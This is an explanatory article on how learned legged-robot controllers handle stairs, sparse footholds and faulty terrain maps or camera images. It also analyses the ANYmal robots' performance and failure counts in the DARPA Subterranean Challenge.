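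*StairMaster* (2026) describes a policy designed for open stairs. Its reward encourages precise footholds and control of the body's pitch, and its network includes a memory to deal with hidden steps and noisy sensor data. A real Go2 used the policy on open stairs with a slope of 55 degrees. At that angle, steps with a rise of 20 centimetres have 14 centimetres horizontally between edges, less than half the depth of the treads in the example above.

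Trials that count falls on grated treads are hard to find. The bars of a grating are a series of edges. A ball-shaped foot with a three-centimetre radius sinks only about four millimetres between bars three centimetres apart, which gives it some extra hold across the bars but little along them. A smaller foot, or one on more widely spaced bars, could drop far enough to catch. Depth sensors may also measure the floor below a grating instead of the tread.

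### What 85 tile steps can tell us

Wu and colleagues report the largest count on a real staircase. On tile stairs with a friction coefficient of 0.38, two learned controllers scored 85 out of 85, while three others scored 24, 18 and 12.

These scores are counted in steps, but those for the other two tests in the same comparison are counted in trials. The researchers write that their robot completed "the 85 steps" 17 seconds faster than the built-in controller. They do not state how many runs this took. At 15.5 centimetres each, 85 steps rise about 13 metres, or roughly four storeys.

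If each of the three weaker controllers made one climb that ended in a fall, they fell once in 25, 19 and 13 steps, a rate of 4 to 8% per step. A controller with a 4% risk per step would climb 85 steps without falling only about 3% of the time. The difference between the two groups is therefore probably real, even though it may come from only five climbs.

The perfect scores don't rule out frequent falls. By the usual statistical rule, 85 steps without a failure are compatible with a risk of up to about 3.5% per step. At that upper limit, a robot would fall on about one in three climbs of a 12-step flight. These estimates treat the steps as independent. If a gait drifts towards the edge over several steps, as in the earlier example, one long staircase could give different results from several short ones.

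The low friction matters less here than it would on a ramp. Standing on a 30-degree ramp needs a μ of at least 0.58. Treads are level, so standing on them needs almost no friction, and a robot that climbs steadily can manage with little. A foot that hangs over an edge needs more, because the overhang formula still applies. With a μ of 0.38, a foot with a radius of three centimetres slips off once its centre is just over one centimetre past the edge. The test includes no count of steps on the way down, where hard landings and braking both need more grip.

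### Why training draws feet to edges

According to *Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), policies learn to step on edges because it saves energy. Reinforcement learning usually penalises effort, so the policy takes short steps and puts its feet on the nearest part of the next surface, which is often the edge. A foot that rests partly on an edge holds well enough in a simulator, where edges are simplified, but on a real step it can slip and leave the robot in a situation that the policy rarely or never met in training.

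The shape of simulated stairs can cause a similar problem. Miki and colleagues first represented stairs as a grid of heights, in which a riser slopes slightly because it runs from one grid point to the next. The policy used these slopes and then did poorly on real stairs, so they rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes, which have vertical faces.

Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for touching edges. Before training, software goes through the simulated terrain and marks every line where two faces meet at a sharp angle. The researchers also spread a set of points through the volume of each foot. Whenever a point enters the zone around a marked edge, the policy loses reward in proportion to

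Σ dᵢ × (vᵢ + 0.001)

where dᵢ is how far point i has entered the zone and vᵢ is its speed. A foot that hits or scrapes an edge at one metre per second costs about a thousand times as much as one that rests on it at the same depth. The penalty therefore acts mainly while the foot is landing or sliding. The policy has no list of edges when it runs on the real robot. It has to recognise them in the images from a depth camera on the head.

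The researchers trained two policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid, one with the penalty and one without, and ran 10 real trials of each on three terrains. A robot passed if it reached the end and stopped without falling.

| Terrain | Simulated success, with and without penalty | Share of foot on the surface, with and without | Real success, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% and 100% | 0.77 and 0.68 | 10/10 and 8/10 |
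| Stairs down | 99.95% and 99.82% | 0.67 and 0.50 | 10/10 and 6/10 |
| Deep gap | 100% and 99.94% | 0.84 and 0.21 | 8/10 and 3/10 |

Ten trials per policy is a small sample. Even if the penalty had no effect on the way down, there would be about a 1 in 23 chance that all four failures happened with the policy that lacked it. But the policy with the penalty failed less often on all three terrains, with 2 failures in 30 trials compared with 13 in 30 for the policy without it.

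The simulated success rates showed almost no sign of this. Both policies completed nearly every simulated descent, and even a policy without a camera completed 99%. The share of the foot resting on the surface was a much better warning sign, especially at the gap. An engineer who tests a stair policy in simulation should therefore check where the feet land as well as whether the robot finishes.

These numbers apply to a robot with long, flat soles, which can tip over an edge even when half the sole is supported. A quadruped's ball-shaped foot is either on the tread or on the corner, so the measured share would mean less. But the reason for the penalty is the same, and Zhu and colleagues took the idea partly from an earlier project on quadruped parkour. For the real stairs, they also used a policy specialised in stairs, because training one policy for every terrain remained difficult.

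### When only a few footholds exist

Most of an ordinary staircase is safe to step on, but stepping stones, beams and broken floors have only small safe patches, which researchers call sparse footholds. Learning by trial and error is very slow on this terrain. If stones cover a fifth of the ground and an untrained policy places its feet at random, it will land ten good steps in a row about once in ten million attempts. Until that happens, it gets no reward for crossing and has no success to learn from.

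Jenelten and colleagues solved this by combining a model-based planner with a learned policy. The planner uses the elevation map to compute where each foot should land. The policy learns to hit these footholds, and it gets more reward the closer a foot lands to its target, even if the robot falls. The policy also trained with simulated map errors, so it can depart from the plan when the robot's body sensor readings contradict the map.

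On flat ground, the feet landed an average of 2.3 centimetres from their targets. The new controller succeeded in all ten trials on the 10-centimetre gap that had caught a robot's hind legs with the 2022 controller. It also made four crossings each of a row of four 60-centimetre gaps and a 1.8-metre-long beam. It crossed a two-metre field of stepping stones, each 20 centimetres square, in all ten runs.

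*Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that works without the planner. The network weights each point of the elevation map according to the surrounding terrain and the robot's current motion. It then adds up the points' features using these weights, so the points with the highest weights have the most influence on the next movement. After training, the highest weights lay on the spots where the feet were about to land, although nobody had marked any footholds as correct.

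This only worked when the policy was trained in two stages, first on simpler terrain with a perfect map, then on harder terrain with noise and map errors. A policy trained with noise from the start did well enough on stairs but worse on stones and beams. One trained on every terrain from the start, with a perfect map, did worst.

In simulation, the new controller's success rate was 26.5% higher than that of Jenelten and colleagues' controller across all the training terrains. The older controller succeeded less than 20% of the time on randomly placed stones 20 centimetres square, although it had crossed real stones of the same size ten times. According to He and colleagues, it failed in simulation because its planner rejects surfaces below a certain size. Sensor noise and map errors in the simulation may also have made the stones appear smaller, and the real stones were regularly arranged.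 On real hardware, ANYmal crossed stones and a beam 19 centimetres wide with the new controller, but the researchers do not report how many attempts this took.

Ordinary stairs do not seem to need this much precision. Jenelten and colleagues retrained a conventional learned policy on their own simulated terrains, and it did as well as their method on stairs and other ground with plenty of footholds. It did worse only on stones, beams, gaps and pallets. A staircase with a missing or broken tread is more like these harder terrains, and a robot trained only on complete stairs may have no suitable response to it.

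## What happens when the robot cannot see the ground, or sees it wrongly?

A perceptive controller can lift the robot's feet before they reach a step, but only if its elevation map matches the real ground. Outdoors and in industrial plants, the map often has gaps or errors. A robot that always relied on the map would stumble in those places, but without it the robot could not prepare for a step in advance. How the policy weighs the map against readings from the leg sensors largely determines whether a bad map only slows the robot down or makes it fall.

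### Missing, false and misplaced readings

The simplest failure is a missing depth reading. Stereo cameras find distances by comparing two images, so they need visible texture and fail on smooth surfaces or where the image is too dark or too bright. Time-of-flight cameras, which time the return of reflected light, often miss dark surfaces and become noisy in sunlight. In snow, which is bright and almost featureless, the stereo cameras that Miki and colleagues used in 2022 could not measure depth, so the robot's map of the ground stayed empty. A covered lens has the same effect. Obstacles also leave parts of the map empty by hiding the ground behind them, which is a particular problem when the robot walks uphill.

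A false reading can make the robot's map show ground where there is none, or a hole in a solid floor. Depth sensors calculate distance as if light travelled in a straight line, so mirror-like surfaces can cause large errors. On a reflective metal floor, ANYmal's map showed a trench. Because the map holds one height per cell, overhanging branches and low ceilings appeared as tall obstacles. Sensors also register the tops of tall grass and deep snow as solid ground, but the foot sinks below them.

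The robot can also store a correct height reading in the wrong place because its estimated position drifts, for example when its feet slip. A five-centimetre shift doesn't change the stored heights on a flat floor, but on stairs with 17-centimetre risers it makes them wrong by 17 centimetres in a strip along every edge, where accuracy matters most. An error in heading shifts distant points more than near ones. A five-degree error moves an edge 70 centimetres away by about six centimetres in the map.

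Software can easily detect an empty map cell, but a false trench looks much like a real one until a foot lands on it. A misplaced staircase may be even harder to detect because its steps have the right shape and height.

### A controller that learns how far to trust its map

Miki and colleagues designed their controller to cope with all three kinds of failure. The map updates 20 times a second and the policy runs 50 times a second. The policy reads the height at 52 points around each foot, on five circles with radii from 8 to 48 centimetres. If the map has no value at a point, the software fills in a random value.

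A student policy learns to imitate a teacher that has perfect information, as in Lee and colleagues' method. The student gets the same body readings as the teacher, but the simulator adds errors to the terrain heights the student receives. The simulator picks one of three map conditions at the start of each run and picks again partway through, so a good map can suddenly become useless.

| Map condition | Share | What it imitates | Height error shared by a foot's points | Height error of each point |
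|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | Normal operation | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Offset | 30% | Position drift or soft ground | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Useless | 10% | Hidden ground or a failed sensor | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Training starts without random errors, and the numbers set the spread of those errors at the end. Separate errors at each point around a foot distort the terrain's shape, while an error shared by all the points only moves the terrain up or down. The simulator also shifts the heights of whole patches of terrain to imitate walking from bare ground into vegetation or deep snow.

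A single set of readings is not enough to tell whether the map is wrong, so the student has a memory. It uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The network combines its inputs into a list of numbers that summarises the terrain and the robot's situation, which the researchers call a belief state. The calculation has three steps:

b′, h_next = RNN(o, l, h)

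α = σ(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ l

Here o stands for the body readings, h for the memory, and l for 96 features that a small network extracts from the noisy heights. The recurrent network, RNN, produces a provisional belief b′ and an updated memory. The network g_a then uses b′ to compute the gate α, which has one value for each of the 96 features, and the function σ keeps these values between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each feature by its gate value. A feature with a gate value close to 1 passes almost unchanged into the final belief b. When the value is close to 0, this direct path closes, and the belief depends on what the recurrent network has computed from all its inputs over time.

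The gate is trained together with the rest of the student, without hand-written rules for when it should close. The training loss is the error in imitating the teacher's actions plus half of a reconstruction error. A decoder estimates the terrain heights, friction and contact forces from the belief state, and the reconstruction error measures how far those estimates are from the true values.

The researchers also trained a student without the gate. On standard stairs with small map errors, the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions averaged 0.854 with the gate and 0.961 without it. With large map errors, the averages were 1.387 and 1.438. The gate therefore reduced the average by 11% when the map was good but by less than 4% when it was bad, and both reductions are small compared with the variation in the data. The gate seems mainly to help the policy make full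 use of a good map. Protection against bad maps probably comes more from training on them and from the memory. Students without a memory could not reconstruct the hidden information at all.

### Foam, clear plastic and covered sensors

Miki and colleagues tested how ANYmal's belief state changes when its map is wrong. They put misleading obstacles in front of the robot and used the decoder to display the terrain heights in its belief state.

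The first obstacle was a foam block, which the sensors measured as solid. The robot prepared to step onto it, but the foam gave way under its foot. On contact, the terrain estimate quickly dropped below the mapped height. The estimate stayed there after the foot lifted off, which suggests that the policy retained information from the contact.

The second was a block of clear acrylic plates, which the sensors did not detect properly. The robot walked as if on flat ground until it bumped into the block. Its estimate of the ground height then rose, and it changed its gait to step up.

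When the researchers covered the sensors completely, the policy received random numbers instead of ground heights. The robot still climbed two steps after touching the first riser, but it landed hard when it came down them.

The paper does not give the number of trials for these tests, so they show how the method works but not how often it fails. In each test, contact revealed the error while the robot still had enough support to respond, and solid ground was within reach of its legs.

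### Why touch finds a step but not a drop

Miki and colleagues concede that their robot might step off a narrow cliff or a stepping stone and fall. The sensors cannot detect the ground behind the edge, so the map has too little information there, and the policy acts as if the surface continues.

Simple geometry explains why a drop is hard to see. If a sensor is at height H above the floor and a distance D from an edge, a line of sight that just clears the edge continues downwards at the same angle. Beyond a drop of depth s, it therefore hides a stretch of ground of length

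s × D / H

A robot approaching a drop or a step down cannot see the ground just past the edge. If its sensor is 50 centimetres above the ground and one metre from the edge, a 17-centimetre step hides the first 34 centimetres of ground past the edge, and a three-metre drop hides the first six metres. The robot's map of those first 34 centimetres is therefore empty in both cases. At 30 centimetres from the edge, the step hides only about 10 centimetres and the drop hides 1.8 metres, so a robot with a sensor that looks steeply downwards could tell them apart. But at one metre per second, it would have only 0.3 seconds to react before the sensor reached the edge.

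A blind controller cannot sense a drop before reaching it, so Lee and colleagues' robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to. A perceptive controller that falls back on touch has the same limitation while its map is unusable.

A robot can respond to a step up, such as a stair, by touch because its foot hits the step while its other feet still support it. At a drop, the only sign is a foot that does not land on time, which also happens at a harmless step down. A policy trained on stairs learns to reach further down and keep walking, which works for a step down but takes the robot over the edge of a larger drop.

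How much time would a robot have to stop? Suppose its centre of mass is 50 centimetres high and 35 centimetres behind its front hips. It trots at one metre per second, and each contact lasts a quarter of a second. When one front foot reaches out over the edge, the other is at the end of its contact, 12.5 centimetres behind its hip and 22.5 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. To avoid tipping over the edge, the robot has to stop its centre of mass before it passes that foot. If the body moves like an upside-down pendulum, it needs a distance of

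v × √(h / g) = 1.0 × √(0.5 / 9.81) ≈ 0.23 metres

where v is the speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. This is all the distance available, so the robot would have to react instantly.

At 0.6 metres per second, the robot needs about 14 centimetres to stop and has 27.5, which leaves 0.23 seconds to react. A foot moving down at one metre per second takes 0.17 seconds to rule out a 17-centimetre step. A slow robot could therefore recognise a drop and stop in time, but only if it keeps its weight on the previous pair of feet until the next pair has landed, which an ordinary trot does not do. Miki and colleagues suggest that a policy that explicitly estimates its own uncertainty could first probe doubtful ground with a foot.

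### How much map error newer controllers tolerate

Some newer controllers can cope with large errors in the mapped height of the ground. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain*, combined a planner that selects footholds with a learned policy that steps on them. They placed one stepping stone 15 centimetres higher than the map indicated. Their 27-kilogram quadruped, Raibo, landed on it and finished the course in all five trials, but five trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 45%.

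The simulated test was larger, with 300 runs for each size of error on the hardest terrain used in training. The robot landed stably on the next foothold in more than 90% of runs for height errors from −5 to 12 centimetres. The robot was more vulnerable when the map showed a foothold lower than it really was. The foot then meets the ground early, probably while still moving fast.

The researchers loaded this map in advance and used motion capture to locate Raibo. They did this because Raibo's own position estimate drifted so much at speeds of up to four metres per second that controlling the robot was nearly impossible, and its cameras could not see many of the footholds. The results show how well the policy tolerates one known error in an otherwise accurate map, which is easier than running on a map built from the robot's own sensors.

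*Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) tests the effect of drift more directly. It starts from the error that researchers commonly add to speed estimates in training, up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction and 0.2 radians per second in rotation. At a walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, hind feet 70 centimetres behind the front feet take about 1.2 seconds to reach the same spot. In that time, a constant, uncorrected error of 0.1 metres per second would shift the map by about 12 centimetres. Random errors partly cancel out, so the real shift is usually smaller.

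When the errors rose from zero to four times the usual level, the success rate dropped by 51.7% for a policy with an accumulated elevation map and by 24.3% for a policy with distance sensors on its feet. Foot sensors measure the ground where the foot is about to step, so they do not need a stored map that can become misaligned with the real ground. However, they can only detect what is close to the foot, which leaves the robot less time to prepare.

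*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) reports that success did not drop, and sometimes rose slightly, when the researchers removed more points from the depth data, or replaced more with random ones, than in training. They attribute this to the map containing more uncertain areas, which made the policy move more cautiously. Miki and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation. When the researchers switched off the upper front camera, the robot still did well on most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles.

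Losing the map altogether limits the terrain a robot can handle, even when it does not cause a fall. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a Go2 with and without an elevation map on terrain that became harder as they improved. The policies with a map reached an average difficulty level of 3.11, and those without one reached 1.4. Both kinds also had to save energy, which discourages the high steps that a blind robot needs as a precaution. Blind policies trained with other rewards can do much better, as Wu and colleagues showed with 30-centimetre obstacles.

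### Policies that work directly from depth images

A policy can also work without an elevation map. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) describes one that computes joint targets directly from depth camera images, so there is no stored map for drift to misalign. But the policy still needs some memory of the ground under its hind feet, and no mapping software filters out errors in the images before they reach it.

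Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a Go2 to stop using its camera when the image becomes unreliable. Their teacher policy loses its elevation map in 40% of simulated runs on ordinary terrain, so it learns to walk both with and without the map. The student policy works from depth images. In training, bursts of corruption lasting 0.1 to 5 seconds blank the image, fill it with noise or cover parts of it. During each burst, the student learns to copy what the teacher does without a map.

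A gate decides when to ignore the image. Unlike the gate in Miki and colleagues' controller, it is either fully open or fully closed. It closes when a reliability score falls below 0.5 and opens again only at 0.8, which prevents rapid switching. One input to the score is an uncertainty estimate, ℓ, for each terrain feature. Its training loss is

½ × [(z − ẑ)² × e^(−ℓ) + ℓ]

where z is the teacher's value for the feature and ẑ the student's estimate from the image. A large ℓ reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate but adds a penalty of its own. The network therefore does best when ℓ equals the logarithm of the squared error it should expect. This makes ℓ a useful warning sign, although Wang and colleagues note that it is not a calibrated measure of terrain error.

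In simulation with strong image corruption, the robot climbed stairs in 95% of trials with the full method and 73% without the gate and the uncertainty estimate. When the teacher had not learned to walk without a map, the student failed every trial, even on fairly flat ground. Learning to walk without a map therefore mattered more than detecting when to do it.

The researchers then tested six kinds of disturbance on the real robot, on flat ground and on stairs with 15-centimetre risers, with five trials for each combination of disturbance, terrain and speed. In a third of the 180 trials, the commanded speed was zero. There were seven failures, all while the robot was moving on stairs:

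| Disturbance | Stairs at 0.5 m/s | Stairs at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Covered camera | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Flashlight shining at the camera | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Waving mirror | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Motion blur | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Image replaced by zeros | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Random noise | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Motion blur, simulated by mixing each image with earlier ones, caused five of the seven failures. Blur is probably harder for the gate to reject than a blank image, because a blurred image of a staircase still looks like a staircase and is only slightly out of date.

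The gate is also less reliable with unfamiliar faults. In simulation, it stayed open in 3.1% of control steps with the kinds of corruption it had trained on, but in 24% of steps with new kinds, such as stripes or patches that resembled reflections. The 24% rate does not show whether the misses were scattered or the gate stayed open throughout certain disturbances, which would be more dangerous.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested their fallback only on rough ground, slopes and stairs, because a blind robot cannot get the information it needs to cross a gap. *CAP* (2026) reports how a Unitree G1 humanoid with a depth camera handled gaps it could not see properly. Its policy keeps using the camera. One network learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from a corrupted one, and another processes the body readings all the time.

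| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Partly covered | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Fully covered | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

Each combination had only five trials, but on the last three courses the robot succeeded in all 15 trials with the camera and in none of 15 with it covered, a difference too large to be chance. Touch alone was enough for stairs but useless at a gap. It was also not enough for the platform, so a blind robot can fail even at a step up if the step is too high. A quadruped has more feet to stand on while one searches for ground, but that foot would still find no ground over a gap.

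Memory helped in these tests when the camera briefly lost its view, but it can also mislead the robot. When the G1 climbed four steps with its camera covered and reached flat ground, it took one more high step, as if the stairs continued. A version that had not practised with faulty terrain information took two extra high steps. This is harmless on a flat floor, but the same kind of error at the top of a descending staircase might cause harm.

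*CAP* also compares repairing the camera image with switching it off. Under heavy but incomplete image corruption in simulation, the repairing policy succeeded in at least 97% of runs on each of platforms, gaps and hurdles. A policy that switched between camera and touch never got across any of them, but it had trained with only light noise. Another version of the switching policy, trained on the same corrupted images, succeeded in 86% of runs under heavy corruption, compared with 98% for the repairing policy, and used touch alone less than 1% of the time. Most of the original difference therefore came from the training, and a partly damaged image was usually still worth using.

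Lidar-based policies need similar training. *JEPLO* (2026) tested several on stairs and boxes with parts of the view hidden, using 500 trials for each policy and pattern of hidden areas. A version trained without hidden areas got much worse under every pattern. One of the other policies did worse on boxes with a clear view than with a partly hidden one, possibly because it had seen so many damaged images in training that clean ones had become unfamiliar.

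### Water, glass and fog

An elevation map can be accurate and still omit a hazard such as spilled water, which is too flat to show up. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026) describes trials of a humanoid robot on three types of flooring, with some obstacles that were clear on the map and others that were missing from it. A policy that used only the map touched the missing obstacles in every trial on all three floors. It touched the clearly mapped ones in 20% of trials on two floors and in none on the third. Touching a hazard does not always make the robot fall, but a robot that cannot detect a puddle steps into it at full speed. Training with noisy maps cannot solve this, because the map contains no error to detect. The robot would need a camera image and software that recognises water.

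According to Miki and colleagues, deeper water can look like an obstacle the robot cannot step on, or reflect so much light that it is missing from the map. A glass wall should have much the same effect as their acrylic block, except that the robot cannot step onto a wall. Fog, dust and smoke scatter the light that depth sensors use, so they can leave gaps in the map or create false obstacles in mid-air.

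Recent controllers have few published success rates for any of these conditions. Miki and colleagues' robot walked through fog, but they do not compare this with the same route in clear air. The closest recent test of reflections is by Wang and colleagues, in which a person waving a mirror caused one failure in 20 moving trials on flat ground and stairs. The mirror disturbed the image only briefly, but a polished floor can disturb it for the length of a corridor, much longer than the five-second bursts in training. If the policy relies on touch for that long, the robot can probably still cross the level floor, but it may reach a staircase at the far end without having seen it.

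## What did the underground competitions show?

Between 2019 and 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots faced darkness, dust, smoke and wet ground. Teams sent robots into a mine, then an unfinished nuclear power plant, and finally a Kentucky cavern with tunnel, urban and cave sections. The robots had to find objects such as backpacks and phones and report where they were. One person outside could send commands, but nobody could go in and pick up a fallen robot. A scored run lasted an hour, so a robot that got its leg trapped early could lose most of its run.

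Team CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, used the quadruped ANYmal at all three events, with a different walking controller each time. The first controller was model-based and read an elevation map. The second was the blind learned controller of Lee and colleagues. The team won the final with the perceptive learned controller of Miki and colleagues. The published accounts come from the team or its members.

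### A corrupted map in a wet mine

The Tunnel Circuit took place in a research mine in Pittsburgh in August 2019. *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team sent in two ANYmals in each of its four runs, and that together they scored one point. A wheeled rover scored the other four in the last run, after neither ANYmal could go further.

The main problem was the elevation map, which the model-based controller used to choose footholds and plan the body's motion. When the map became corrupted, the controller made the wrong movements and the robot could not continue its mission. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute the corruption to foot slips and to bad data from the stereo camera, for example over puddles. The controller had a reflex for steadying the robot after a major slip, but the robot could still put its next foot in the wrong place if the map was misplaced.

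Here the triggering condition was a puddle or a slip, and the functional insufficiency was that the controller acted on the map even when the map was wrong. The team later compared three sensors and found that the stereo camera and a time-of-flight camera both missed data on wet ground. A lidar worked better, but its measurements were sparser and it weighed 920 grams, compared with 72 grams for the stereo camera.

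Some failures in the mine had causes other than a corrupted map. The team also ran a wheeled ANYmal under a model-based controller that used no terrain perception. Its wheels slipped in the mud, and the slipping got worse at higher speed. The robot used a fixed trotting gait on all terrain, and the team had rarely tested it underground.

### What the "zero failure rate" leaves out

For the Urban Circuit in the power plant in February 2020, CERBERUS switched to the blind learned controller, so bad map data could no longer make the robot misplace its feet. The team still used a map to decide where the robot could go, but built it with the lidar instead of the stereo camera. It also raised the walking speed from 0.2 to 0.45 metres per second, although the team's later report gives the 2019 speed as 0.3.

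Lee and colleagues report that their controller drove two ANYmals in four 60-minute missions with a "zero failure rate", but they do not say what they counted as a failure. One robot walked down a staircase with 18-centimetre steps and a slope of about 45 degrees, much steeper than the 30-degree staircase in Miki and colleagues' obstacle course.

The team's own report describes several robots that stopped early. Tranzatto and colleagues give a detailed account of two of the four runs, with two ANYmals, called Bear and Badger, in each:

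| Run | Robot | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha course, second run | Badger | Explored the main area of the upper floor, then stopped at a dead end because of a software bug |
| Alpha course, second run | Bear | Went down a first flight of stairs under remote control and could not go on, with no reason given |
| Beta course, second run | Badger | Explored much of the upper floor, then got stuck on an obstacle and could not recover |
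| Beta course, second run | Bear | Kept exploring, with more and more help from the supervisor, and found three objects |

Badger got stuck where it had no radio link, so the supervisor could not help. In all, three of the four robots stopped early, but the report does not attribute any of these stops to a fall.

This fits the zero failure rate if a failure means a fall, but not if it means that the robot can no longer carry out its mission. Lee and colleagues use the word in both senses elsewhere in their paper. They describe failures in the forest after which an operator had to reset the robot. In their step tests, a robot failed if it did not get all its legs over the step, whether or not it fell, and Badger would count as a failure by that standard.

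Tranzatto and colleagues attribute the incident mainly to the state machine, the program that switches the robot between exploring, returning and recovering. It had no working response for a robot stuck on an obstacle. That explains why Badger stayed stuck, but the walking controller also failed to get it over or off the obstacle. In ISO's terms, this looks like a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because either a controller that could free the robot or a program that could back it out might have saved the run.

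The zero is also hard to turn into a rate. Four missions with two robots could give at most eight hours of walking, and the actual total was lower because some robots started late or stood still for part of a run. Neither paper gives the distance they walked. The team's report is also inconsistent about the feet, describing them as points in some passages and flat in another. The difference matters because, according to the same report, point feet are prone to slip and flat feet have more robust traction.

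The change from 2019 to 2020 is still encouraging, since corrupted maps had stopped robots in the mine and the new controller did not depend on maps. But the team changed both the controller and the sensor, and the course moved from a mine to the inside of a building. The Urban Circuit therefore does not show how the blind controller would have performed in the mud in Pittsburgh.

### 1,738 metres without a fall

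By the final in September 2021, the team had moved to a newer and stronger ANYmal, which weighed 55 kilograms with its equipment. Miki and colleagues write that their perceptive controller took four of these robots over 1,700 metres through all three types of terrain "without a single fall". The team's report on the final, by Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, also says that no ANYmal fell. Its figures for the scored run, called the Prize Round, add up to 1,738 metres:

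| Robot | Time on course | Distance | Share of time operating | Stops described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 240 m | 31.1% | Stuck behind a moving obstacle until the end of the round |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 687 m | 69% | Caught on a scaffolding pole |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 311 m | 34.1% | – |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 500 m | 57.5% | Stuck behind a moving obstacle until the supervisor intervened |

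The robots operated for about 104 of their combined 214 minutes on the course, at an average of about 0.28 metres per second. Some of the idle time was unrelated to the ground. In the last seven minutes, for example, the supervisor was choosing which finds to report and sent no new exploration goals. But three of the four robots got stuck at least briefly. None fell, though over the distance they covered, that is compatible with a rate of up to about one fall per 580 metres.

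The team deliberately kept the speed at 0.7 metres per second, although the robot could walk faster than one metre per second. A slower robot has more room for error on a slippery floor. At a friction coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 25 centimetres to stop from 0.7 metres per second, compared with 73 centimetres from the controller's top speed of 1.2 metres per second. The result is therefore evidence about a robot walking at a moderate pace.

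DARPA had added moving obstacles to the Prize Round, such as a mechanism that closed an opening after a robot passed through. One of them blocked ANYmal 1 in the tunnel section. A monitoring program detected that the robot was not making progress and commanded it to retrace its steps, but the obstacle was in the way. Only the supervisor could cancel the command, and he or she had no radio link to the robot. ANYmal 4 got stuck in a similar way while walking back to its starting point, but it was within radio range, so the supervisor sent it somewhere else.

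ANYmal 2 got caught on the pole because up to half a second passed between the planner issuing a path and the robot starting to follow it. At 0.7 metres per second, a robot covers 35 centimetres in that time. The planner first chose to pass the pole on the right, then on the left, then on the right again. Meanwhile, the robot moved so close that its sensors could no longer detect the pole, which disappeared from the map. Every new path then led straight through the pole. After about 20 seconds the robot drifted left and came free, though no software had recognised the problem.

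Maps also became corrupted again, but the same kind of fault that had ended a mission in the mine in 2019 now only halted the robot. In one case, the robot's position estimate drifted and the mapped ground rose to the robot's knees. The planner then classified the robot's own position as impossible and could not find a path. The software detected this, deleted the map and planned again. Miki and colleagues had also trained their controller with bad maps, so walking no longer depended on a correct map.

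### A foot caught in a railway track

The 1,738 metres do not include two shorter preliminary runs on the days before. In the first, an ANYmal exploring the tunnel section got a foot stuck in a railway track. According to Tranzatto and colleagues, the robot kept trying to move forward, its motors demanded too much current, and it shut down.

A likely explanation is that the rail held the foot while the policy kept commanding a step forward. The joints could not reach their targets, so torque and current stayed high. Freeing the foot would probably have taken movements very different from normal walking, and Miki and colleagues' controller cannot make them.

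The team describes the incident as a shutdown, not a fall, but it put the robot out of action as completely as a fall would have. On a slope or a staircase, it could also have made the robot fall. A count of falls in the Prize Round excludes this incident, both because it happened outside that round and because it was classed as a shutdown.

### How the path planner kept robots off difficult ground

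In these competitions, other software determined much of the ground that the walking controller had to cope with. At the Urban Circuit, the exploration planner looked for unmapped space and did not account for how well a legged robot could cross the terrain. A separate safety program checked the map up to 30 centimetres ahead in the direction of travel, which at 0.45 metres per second gave the robot two-thirds of a second to stop. If the program classed the ground there as impassable, the robot stopped, backed up a fixed distance and marked the area as off limits before planning a new route. The frequent stops slowed the missions, and sometimes the supervisor had to step in.

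For the final, the team added a navigation planner made for ANYmal. It represents the robot as one box for the body and one for the reach of each leg. A position is valid only if the body's box is clear of obstacles and all four leg boxes touch ground suitable for a foothold. A small neural network, trained on 20 hand-labelled maps, uses the shape of the ground to predict where a foot can stand.

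Another network estimates how risky and how slow each movement would be. It learned this from simulated runs in which a walking policy received random commands on random terrain. The planner then looks for the path with the lowest total cost, which in simplified form is

cost = time + 5 × risk

The planner therefore chooses a riskier path only if it saves a lot of time. The team set the weights this way because a single navigation failure could end a mission, whereas a detour would only delay the robot.

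This visibly affected how ANYmal moved in the Prize Round. It went around high railway tracks where it could. Where it had to cross them, it first turned so that it could walk along with the rail between its legs. It also did not go through the narrow gap between two construction cones, although the exploration planner sent it there several times.

The planners were also conservative on stairs. In the Prize Round, ANYmal did not climb a staircase that the exploration planner had chosen. In the first preliminary run, the navigation planner rejected a short flight of stairs, so the supervisor had to guide the robot himself. On a long flight down, the lidar on top of the robot could not detect the bottom, so the exploration planner found no path, and the supervisor ordered the robot down directly. Here, hidden ground beyond an edge made the robot stop rather than step down blindly.

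Avoiding difficult ground can reduce the number of falls more than a better controller would. If a robot falls on one flight of stairs in ten, its chance of falling at least once on a mission with ten flights is about 65%. If the planner avoids nine of those flights, the chance drops to 10% with the same controller. The absence of falls in the final therefore reflects the combined work of the controller, the planner and the supervisor, on ground that they had mostly selected as safe. An operator who uses the same controller without such a planner cannot expect the same record.

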